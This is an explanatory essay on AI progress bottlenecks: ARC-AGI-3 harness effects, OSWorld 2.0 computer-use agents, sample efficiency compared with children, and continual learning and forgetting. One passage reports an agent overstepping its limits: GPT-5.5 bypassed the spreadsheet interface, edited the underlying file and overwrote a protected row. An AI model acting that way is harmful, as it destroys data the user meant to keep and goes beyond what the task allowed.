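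OpenAI had noticed that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work the game out afresh at every move when it lost its reasoning from earlier moves. This may be why extra reasoning helps so much in the Standard harness but hardly matters in the adapter. Oddly, turning reasoning off works better than setting it to low in the Standard harness, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

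### Which score to compare

ARC Prize compares models by their Standard scores because every model earns that score with the same minimal interface. Each company designs its own memory features, so scores from different companies' adapters would mix the quality of the model with the quality of the company's software. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that Astra's adapter preserves. In addition, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

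The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. It hired researchers to build some around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. A harness like this can contain its designers' ideas about how to play, and those ideas may not help elsewhere.

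OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no advice about the games, and the company already uses them in its products. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions they were not trained for. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they kept their memories from one move to the next. The Standard harness is therefore a fair way to compare models with each other, but it probably puts them at a disadvantage when they are compared with people.

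Nobody retrained Astra between the two runs, so the gap shows that its weights already held nearly all the ability these games require. The runs differed both in keeping the reasoning and in summarising the record, so the gap does not show which helped more. The score of 99.9% is so close to the maximum that it reveals little about how much better Astra is than people. However, when Astra ran in the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

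Better access does not account for all of the improvement. With the Standard harness on the private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Astra scored 62.7%, so replacing Sol with Astra gained about 55 points with no change of harness. OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. Astra scored higher than that on the harder games with the poorer harness. The rival view therefore has some merit too, because better memory did not raise Sol to Astra's level.

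Many comparisons of these scores change two or three things at once. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* warns that Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% come from different harnesses, but they also come from different games.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. The adapter also preserves what the model works out during one game, which is much less than lasting memory.

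None of this looks like a fundamental barrier. ARC Prize expects the companies to build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as outside software wrapped around GPT-3. Models can also build some of their own tools. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, the model produced map readers, planners and search programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program and later added programs for combat and moving patrols.

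### Office work through a screen

A computer-use agent is a model that operates ordinary software, usually by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Such agents have caught up with people on short tasks. According to DevStyler, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 72.4% for people. Most tasks in the original OSWorld take a person only a few minutes.

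XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads the guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, checks them against bank records and fills in an old-fashioned web form. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user. A second model with a fixed set of facts plays the user, and the researchers host their own copies of the websites.

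XLANG Lab checks the final result of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints and reports two scores. Full completion requires an agent to pass every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, as Epoch AI explains. If an agent had a 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, and its mistakes were independent, its partial score would be 97%, but it would complete only 44% of the tasks.

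Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% and Astra's 72.6% are not comparable, because the first is for full completion and the second is a partial score. Opus 4.8's partial score in the same test was 54.8%. Even that score is not directly comparable with Astra's, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for a later version of the test and only for the tasks that work without internet access.

Steel.dev, which tracks results on the test, listed newer scores in November 2026. Snorkel AI, which ran two of the models in the table, helped create the test.

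| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, with its own harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

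On the offline tasks, Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.2%, only 2.4 points below Astra. Astra may therefore fully complete about a third of the tasks on the whole test, though that is a guess. Fable 5.1's score is the highest, but Anthropic changed both the tasks and the marking.

XLANG Lab's own analysis of the runs suggests that ability is the main problem. The lab found that agents could usually handle the screen and write code, but forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

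A small test that eased one interface limit supports the same conclusion. XLANG Lab let Opus 4.8 send several actions at once instead of waiting for a new screenshot after each one. The share of tasks it fully completed rose from 18.5% to 20.6%, or about two more tasks out of 108. Opus 4.7 fully completed about five more tasks, but its partial-credit score hardly changed. Chance could explain some of these small gains.

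The harness may still cause some of the forgetting, as it did in the games. XLANG Lab found that agents often kept their only record of a task in compressed reasoning and lost details by the end. OpenAI has since given Astra a way to keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session in Codex, its tool for programmers. Running OSWorld 2.0 with that feature on and off would show how much forgetting it prevents.

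### Why progress was slow

In June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argued that computer use had improved much more slowly than coding because its tasks are harder to repeat. Computer use seems well suited to reinforcement learning, because a program can often check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted the form, but a task must also be easy to repeat. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of the same project, whereas Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase on its live website.

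Suppose a person learns an expenses system after five claims, while a model needs 10,000 attempts of 40 minutes each. The practice would take about 280 days on one copy of the system, but less than seven hours on 1,000 copies running at once. Each copy must also reset after every attempt, which a real employer's accounts department would not do.

Developers can build copies of popular programs and websites, but Patel says this takes a lot of labour. OSWorld 2.0 gives his claim some support, since it required building 31 websites and preparing consistent emails, accounts and files. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can write accurate copies itself. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have already risen a good deal since June, though it's unclear from the scores whether more practice on copied websites was the reason.

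The underlying problem is weak learning, as it is with the shortage of robot data. A model that could learn from five claims could use the real system instead of a copy. Copies of websites would help models learn office software, but Patel doubts that anyone could make equivalent copies for winning a court case or building a company.

He also mentions that models see much less good visual material than text during their main training, and that video fills up the context window quickly. This probably held agents back, but it explains less of what remains. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right item in a screenshot, Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. Astra thus made about two-thirds fewer errors, but on OSWorld 2.0 it missed only a fifth fewer checkpoints. Better eyesight seems to have left most of the other difficulties in place. (ScreenSpot-Pro uses still images, so it can't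 rule out trouble with video.)

Cost is a third possible explanation. Opus 4.8's best run cost about $72 per task. It completed 20.6% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. At $72 per attempt, practising one task 10,000 times would cost over $700,000, though a developer pays less than its customers to run its own model.

Whether a bigger budget would help depends on the model. In Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks for about $1,900 with a lower step limit. When XLANG Lab allowed it up to 500 steps per task, the total cost was about $2,750 and it still completed 13%, so something other than the budget was limiting it. The larger budget raised Opus 4.7's full completion rate from 4.6% to 13.9%.

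Costs are also falling. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says the new Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on another test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost.

### Telling an interface fault from an ability fault

When an agent fails at office work, three comparisons can help to find the cause.

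- Give the same model the same tasks through the screen and then through direct access to the programs, for example by letting it run commands and edit files. A large improvement suggests that the screen was the problem.
- Put different models in the same harness. If a newer model succeeds where an older one fails, the interface was good enough for the task.
- Run a substitution test, with a person limited to the model's view and actions, to measure how much the interface costs.

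Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks through the screen and 36 with direct access, and a newer model completes 55 through the screen. A person completes 95 with an ordinary computer and 75 when restricted to the model's screenshots and clicks, so the restriction lowers the person's score by 20 tasks. The older model completes 45 fewer tasks than the person does under the same restriction, so its main problem is ability. The newer model completes 20 fewer, so better access and better ability might matter about equally for it.

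Changing something else can easily spoil each comparison. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds direct commands to screen control on OSWorld 2.0, but it also uses a different model than XLANG Lab did to judge the work and simulate the user. *VISTA* (2026) runs Opus 5 through Anthropic's software and GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's, so a difference between their scores could come from either the model or the software.

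Direct access can also change the task. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked through the spreadsheet properly but missed an approval. The experimenter has to check that a shortcut leaves everything as the user wanted it.

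The model's loss of memory is the hardest condition to impose on a person. One way to do it would be a relay in which each player of an ARC-AGI-3 game makes a single move and passes written notes to the next. If the players did badly, the Standard harness would be a poor interface even for people, whereas if they did well, Astra's lower score would reflect poor note-taking. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) records people thinking aloud as they play, which could help show what the notes need to contain.

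Two failures in OSWorld 2.0 show how a person's result under the same conditions would distinguish interface faults from other faults. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the page, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person who saw only occasional screenshots and whose clicks arrived seconds late would miss it too, so that is an interface fault. In the purchase-order task, a chat message changes the spending rules while the agent is working, and the agent keeps following the old ones. A person with the same delayed view could still read the message and change the order, so a faster interface would not fix that failure.

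## Whether machines need too much data to learn

A shortage of demonstrations holds robots back, and computer-use agents seem to need far more practice than office workers do. Critics trace both problems to low sample efficiency, meaning that machines gain much less skill than people do from the same amount of data. If the critics are right, machines would do well at programming, where examples are plentiful, and badly at tasks where examples are scarce, such as running a particular company.

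### Counting a childhood

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, by the estimate in *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, likewise write that children can acquire language from less than that. Developers train large models on tens of trillions of tokens. For a model trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, the ratio is

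3 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁸ = 300,000.

(At four tokens to three words, a strict comparison gives about 225,000.)

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that leading models train on close to a million times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. He assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, and that the models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Only the upper end of that range gives a ratio near a million, while 30 trillion tokens gives 150,000. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, cite a generous estimate of 1.4 billion tokens for a person's first ten years of language, which would reduce the ratio for 30 trillion tokens to about 21,000.

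Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that such counts leave out nearly everything a child takes in. He allows 16,000 waking hours in the first four years and two million nerve fibres from the eyes, each carrying about one byte a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

At three bytes per token, the model's text comes to 9 × 10¹³ bytes, so the four-year-old has had slightly more data. LeCun thinks that text alone is too poor a source and that machines should learn from video.

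| What the count covers | A person's total | The model's data, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard by age 12 | 10⁸ words | 300,000 |
| Language by adulthood (Patel) | 2 × 10⁸ tokens | 150,000 |
| Ten years of language, generous estimate | 1.4 × 10⁹ tokens | 21,000 |
| All the senses by adulthood (within Patel's range) | 10¹¹ tokens | 300 |
| Signals from the eyes by age four (LeCun) | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.8 |

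LeCun's figure counts all the data the nerves carry, much of which is repetitive. By his count, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes, but learns very little. Byrnes, in a reply to the LessWrong essay, recalls that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain from the senses is visual, yet people born blind grow up just as intelligent as others. He adds that anyone who counts what a child sees should also count the images that models train on. So the amount of visual data probably doesn't explain why children learn language from so few words.

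All these ratios compare the data each learner used, which may be much more than it needed. A model trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens has learned more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any 12-year-old. Warstadt and colleagues, reporting on a contest held in 2023, put the usual gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Today's ratios are larger, probably more because developers have added text than because models learn less from each page. To compare the learners fairly, we have to pick a skill and measure how much data each one needs to reach it.

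### What a person brings to a new task

Driving is one such skill. Patel says a teenager learns it in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system, and that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads. At 25 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 4,300 times the roughly 93,000 waking hours in 16 years, and Waymo's is about 86 times. Tesla's figure is within Patel's range, but Waymo's is below it unless one adds the billions of miles that Waymo simulates. It is also unclear how many of Tesla's miles its program learned from.

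The essay suggests that the gap in driving may also arise because the program has to fit into the car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights of 4 bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses, and larger networks usually need less data to reach the same skill.

The essay describes a 2018 experiment that shows how much people rely on what they already know. Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then changed its appearance without changing its rules. For example, they replaced ladders, keys and monsters with plain blocks, or turned the whole game on its side. When they hid the main clues about objects all at once, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Many players said they had fallen back on memorising moves. The researchers also tested a learning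 program on a smaller, related game. Removing the meaning of the objects hardly affected its performance, because the program had never used that meaning.

This is a deprivation test for prior knowledge, and it suggests that such knowledge made the players at least ten times faster. It can't show whether they were born with that knowledge, because they were adults who had seen ladders before.

### What fits in a genome

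The objection that evolution did part of the training applies to data as well as computation. Patel answers that the human genome, at about three billion letters, is far too small to hold a trained network, since leading models take up terabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different lesson from the same mismatch in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), arguing that the genome supplies a design that makes learning fast.

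Each letter of DNA is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. Moravec also thought the genome was too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. Such a list would have to identify the target of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the ratio is about 6 million. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the ratio at a million or more and calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

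The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, and Zador thinks those rules produce much of the ability that people credit to learning. Many animals can walk, swim or hunt soon after birth, with almost no examples to learn from. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) uses this idea to predict that the smaller a species' genome is relative to its brain, the more the species should depend on learning after birth.

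Researchers have imitated the bottleneck in artificial networks. They give each neuron a short label, and a small "genomic" network uses the labels of two neurons to calculate the weight between them. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. If each label has 10 bits, a genomic network with 20 inputs, 50 units in the middle and one output has only 1,050. Training adjusts those 1,050 weights until the large network they generate does its task well.

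In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues reported compressing several standard networks by orders of magnitude in this way. Before any further training, a generated network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one. The compressed design also helped the network adapt to new tasks, but only on complex problems. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that the generated weights kept a simple, regular pattern as a network took on more tasks, while directly trained weights became more complicated for the tasks learned last.

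These results make Zador's argument more plausible because they show that a short code can give a network a strong start. But the researchers found each code by training on the same kind of tasks they wanted the network to do. Nobody knows what code would give a machine the same start as a child.

Patel, like Byrnes, thinks evolution may have found good settings for learning, and he adds that it may also have found good goals for learning to pursue. But he points out that this doesn't explain why a model still needs so much data after it has been trained on the internet. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. According to Patel, each new skill that developers want a model to have takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes.

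### Built-in knowledge or more computation

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues proposed a list of what a machine should start with. Two items are things infants grasp early, how physical objects behave and that other people have goals. The others are ways of learning: building causal models of the world, combining known parts into new wholes, and using earlier learning to speed up later learning. Lake and colleagues wanted machines to have all of this, whether engineers built it in or the machines learned it, and did not insist that all of it is innate in people.

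In the Atari video game Frostbite, for example, a DeepMind program that had practised for about 924 hours scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton makes the main argument against building in such knowledge, which is that general methods win as computation grows. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where programming in human understanding was satisfying and helped for a while. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, so he would build in only general methods that let a machine discover them for itself.

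Later results on Atari games favour Sutton on knowledge and Lake on method. The LessWrong essay describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns each game from about two hours of play, or 400,000 frames. Its median score across the games was 1.29, on a scale where the human baseline is 1. DeepMind's program had used 200 million frames, 500 times as many. As Sutton would recommend, nobody told EfficientZero V2 what a ladder or a key is. But it learns a model of each game and plans ahead with it, and building models of the world is on Lake's list. It still does badly at long games with rare rewards, where a person can guess that a key opens a door.

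Sutton's lesson is about computation, but machines here lack data, so the lesson helps only if developers can make up for missing data with extra computation. To some extent they can. The essay reports that reading the same text up to four times is almost as good as reading four times as much new text. In one experiment with synthetic text, researchers trained a model to write new documents related to those it had, which gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. Another group first trained a network on shifting patterns of coloured cells generated by a simple program, and the network then learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. These gains are useful but small compared with a factor of 20,000 or more.

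Larger networks also save data, though a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 suggests a limit. It predicts a model's loss, or average error in guessing the next token, from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides a computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would make the size term vanish. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss, which allows D to shrink by

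1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel puts the figure at about ten and concludes that scaling up current models can't close a gap of thousands or more. He thinks the brain must follow a different curve. The formula comes from networks far smaller than a brain, so it may not hold at the brain's size. But if it is roughly right, size explains only a small part of the difference.

Children learn language without trillions of words, so no law of logic or physics requires that much data. At most, we are missing an idea for how machines could learn from less. The Atari results show that better methods can greatly reduce the need for data, at least in a small and predictable world.

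### Training on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits training data to a child's level and lets researchers change almost everything else. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the current rules. A model may train on 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and go through them about ten times. Entrants can choose their own text or use the organisers' mixture of speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. They may also use a larger model as a teacher, but any training text it generates counts towards the word limit.

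*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 submitted models. Among models trained on 100 million words, the best new one averaged 39.0 points, compared with 43.5 for the best version of the previous year's winner. Among those trained on 10 million words, two new models averaged 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best older one. The average combines accuracy with measures of how closely a model's behaviour resembles a person's, such as whether the same words are difficult for both, so 43.5 does not mean 43.5% of human ability. On the language tests alone, the best scores were 63.0 with 100 million words and 58.3 with 10 million.

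How close the models come to people depends largely on what the test measures. On BLiMP, where a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, some of these small models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding, they fell short of both Llama and people. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, scores stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give. A study to which Charpentier and colleagues gave an award found that models trained on 100 million words are far behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as the rule to stay relevant.

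So a machine can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, which counts against the strongest versions of the claim about data, but with present methods it can't learn what most of the sentences are about. Adding pictures or a teacher has not helped much yet, even though children learn much of this by looking, handling things and asking questions. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry with a teacher beat the best text-only entries, and that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied was partly responsible, and a model in a paper at the 2025 workshop did beat the organisers' models by mixing words and images differently.

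The 2026 contest added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. A page hosted by FriendliAI lists one entry's self-reported average as about 45 to 47, compared with 38.9 for the best of the organisers' models. The entry's score isn't comparable with the English results.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues tried a more lifelike source of data. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a child in Australia wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said to him. The video covered about 1% of his waking life in that period. The network learned to match words with what was in view when they were spoken. In a test of matching a word such as "ball" to one of four frames from the child's video, it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.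 CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. With photographs of objects on a plain background, the network trained on the child's video scored only about 35%.

The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or people, so the result shows that a child could learn some first words by simple association. Later results were mixed. Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, without any words, and these networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on the photographs in ImageNet. Bria Long and colleagues then collected 493 hours of video from multiple children. They found that results improved with more video, but the networks were still worse, especially at vision, than those trained on carefully chosen images. A camera also can't record what a child learns by deciding where to look and what to pick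 up.

### Learning within the context window

Some developers think none of this matters much in practice. As Patel describes their view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They think it matters more how quickly the finished model learns from its context window. According to the LessWrong essay, a leading model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all levels once its harness preserved its reasoning.

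Models acquire this ability to learn quickly through slow training. Charpentier and colleagues, who organise BabyLM, looked into testing models through the prompt alone, with no examples and no further training. They concluded that the models had seen too little data to learn reliably from the prompt. They cite research in which the circuits needed for such learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This requirement is not a problem for a company that has already trained a model on trillions of tokens, provided the model can then learn from whatever the user brings.

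Learning from examples in the context window works well when there are few of them. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the window were as useful as training the weights on 5,000. But accuracy peaked as examples were added and fell sharply beyond about 900. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages that no model could have seen before. Models learned a language better through weight training than by reading examples in the window, and repeating examples in the window worsened the results. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested the two methods, separately and combined, on up to about 150 examples and found that a smaller model using both often beat a larger one using only the window.

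Better designs may improve the learning itself. Lee and colleagues built models that pause after every 256 tokens and process them again, which they call sleep. With one extra pass, a model could predict the rest of an unfamiliar program equally well after seeing 2.1 times less of it, and with three extra passes, 2.4 times less. The models had at most 1.2 billion weights, and the extra passes multiplied the computation needed for training. Lee and colleagues think a substantial gap between models and people remains.

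Their evidence for that gap is Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, who measured how fast AI agents and people improve during long tasks. The tasks, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program, have no known best answer, so there is always room for a better one. The researchers compared agents with a learner that gains nothing from experience, one that starts afresh each time and keeps its best attempt. If one such learner makes n attempts and another makes m, the chance that the best of them all belongs to the first is n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, this is a lead of

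400 × log₁₀(n/m).

Every tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds 400 points. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts should gain more than that.

Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 tasks. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining less than that on the combined results. Past a certain point, starting over helped the agents more than continuing from their own history. On one task, splitting the tokens among three separate sessions and keeping the best answer beat a single long session by 264 points.

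In seven programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days, each doubling of the time brought the best human contestants larger gains than the one before. Liu and colleagues reran one of those contests with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 for up to three days. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, and the ten best human contestants overtook them within days.

This is the best evidence so far that learning within the context window slows down while human learning continues, but it has weaknesses. Only that one contest compares people and agents by elapsed time. The human group includes only top finishers, which favours people who were still improving at the end. The agents also produced far more text than fits in the window, so the harness had to keep summarising their earlier work, and information lost in the summaries may explain some of the slowdown.

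The view that a model needs large amounts of data only once is therefore sound for jobs it can learn from a short briefing, and for common jobs that developers can cover in training. It is weaker for skills that take a person weeks to acquire. Developers can produce some of the missing examples by letting a model practise or think for longer, which works best where a program can check the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that a shortage of data will slow progress without stopping it.

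### Giving both learners the same practice

Byrnes describes a result that would show that known methods can learn as people do. A general learning program of a known kind would spend the equivalent of 18 years in simulated worlds, watching videos and reading books. It would then drive as well as a person after 30 hours of practice in a real car with very little instruction. Byrnes is sure that no existing program could do this. The LessWrong essay also says that some ideas are missing but predicts that they will resemble present methods. It gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some ordinary improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

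Researchers could test the practical claim, that machines fail wherever data is scarce, with a different, cheaper experiment. They could choose 50 skills that no training data covers, such as speaking an invented language, repairing a newly designed machine or following a company's private procedures. Adult beginners and a model that has finished training would get the same 40 hours of material and practice in each skill. Both would take tests on new problems after 1, 10 and 40 hours.

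Suppose the beginners average 15%, 40% and 75% on the three tests. If the model came within five points of the beginners' average after 40 hours on at least 40 of the skills, the claim would be false, however much the model had read beforehand. If the model scored 50% after the first hour and only 55% after the last hour, the claim would hold for skills that take time to learn. A test that stopped after an hour would lead to the wrong conclusion, because the model would still be far ahead.

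The skills would have to be really new, since an invented language modelled on Latin would mostly test what the model already knew. The model should be free to reread the material a thousand times, change its weights or practise in a simulation it built from the material, because the claim is about data, not computation. It should not get extra examples from human experts, since machines supposedly can't learn without a supply of them.

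## Whether machines must keep learning after training

Language models lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skill from experience after the main training without losing earlier skill. A model that has learned a company's procedures from its context window loses them once they leave it, whereas a person who has practised a skill for 40 hours still has most of it a month later. People who think this lack is the main bottleneck expect machines to do well at jobs that can be explained in a briefing and to stall at jobs where competence builds up over months.

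The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use. Developers don't do this, partly because new training tends to erase old skills.

### How a network forgets

Suppose a tiny network estimates the price of a café order by adding one weight for each coffee and another for each cake. It first trains on an order of a coffee and a cake for £4. Both weights start at zero and rise together until each is £2, which gives the right total. The network then trains on a coffee alone for £3. This order has no cake, so only the coffee weight changes, from £2 to £3. The network now prices the first order at £5 instead of £4.

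A coffee at £3 and a cake at £1 would fit both orders, and the network can represent those values. It doesn't learn them because the price of a coffee alone gives no information about the earlier order.

Large networks use each weight for many skills, so new training can damage many of them at once. This effect is now usually called catastrophic forgetting. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers described it in 1989, when they trained networks on one task after another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that modern language models still have this problem, and that some evidence suggests larger ones forget more.

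A network that never changed would keep its old skills but could not learn new ones. Researchers call the ability to keep old skills stability and the ability to learn new ones plasticity. Most remedies for forgetting trade some of one for more of the other.

### Ways to stop the forgetting

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. When the order for coffee and cake is repeated, the estimate of £5 is £1 too high, so training lowers both weights by 50p, to £2.50 for coffee and £1.50 for cake. Training on the coffee alone then raises its weight back to £3, which leaves the estimate for the joint order 50p too high. Each round halves the error, and the weights approach £3 and £1.

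Replay also works on language models. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites research in which a model kept its earlier language abilities while learning new tasks with replay, but forgot catastrophically without it. However, replay requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. Another group reduced forgetting without storing old data by having the model write its own practice examples of earlier tasks.

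A second remedy protects the weights that matter for old skills by adding a penalty for changing them. If c and k are the weights for coffee and cake, training on the coffee alone would minimise

(c − 3)² + λ[(c − 2)² + (k − 2)²]

where λ sets the strength of the protection. With λ = 1, the coffee weight settles at £2.50, and the network is 50p out on both orders. With λ = 9, it settles at £2.10, which makes the old order only 10p wrong but the new one 90p wrong. The penalty misses the solution that fits both orders because it protects each price separately, whereas the first order fixed only their sum. Protecting combinations of weights would help, but a network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

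James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version of this method in 2017. It estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and protects the important ones more strongly. Their network retained much more skill at ten Atari games than an unprotected one, though it didn't match ten separate networks, one for each game.

Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. The café network could keep both prices at £2 and gain a third weight, a £1 surcharge for a coffee alone. It would then price both orders correctly, but it would charge £4 for two cakes instead of £2, because the new weight adds an exception without correcting the price of a cake.

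Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular method of this kind. It leaves a large table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables to it. A layer that connects 4,096 units to 4,096 others has about 16.8 million weights, while two tables of 4,096 by 8 together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The method suits small changes. Transformer compares the result to a sticky note in a cookbook, which could not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

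Google has tried building the remedy into the network's design. Its Titans model, first described in December 2024, has a small memory module that changes its weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, extends the idea to a hierarchy of layers that change at different speeds. If a fast layer changed after every page and a slow one after every thousand, a passing detail would alter the fast layer and soon fade, while a recurring pattern would gradually reach the slow one.

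Hope, Google's prototype of Nested Learning, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google also didn't test whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Nested Learning probably made the model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the Nested Learning paper's lead author, said he doubted that the work was enough by itself.

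Continual backpropagation deals with another fault, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported the method in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks to tell apart one pair of ImageNet categories after another. Accuracy on the newest pair fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. Networks trained with continual backpropagation stayed able to learn. The method keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the output and occasionally resets a few of the least useful units. It gives them random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the reset has no immediate effect on the output. It doesn't reset them again until they have had time to become useful.

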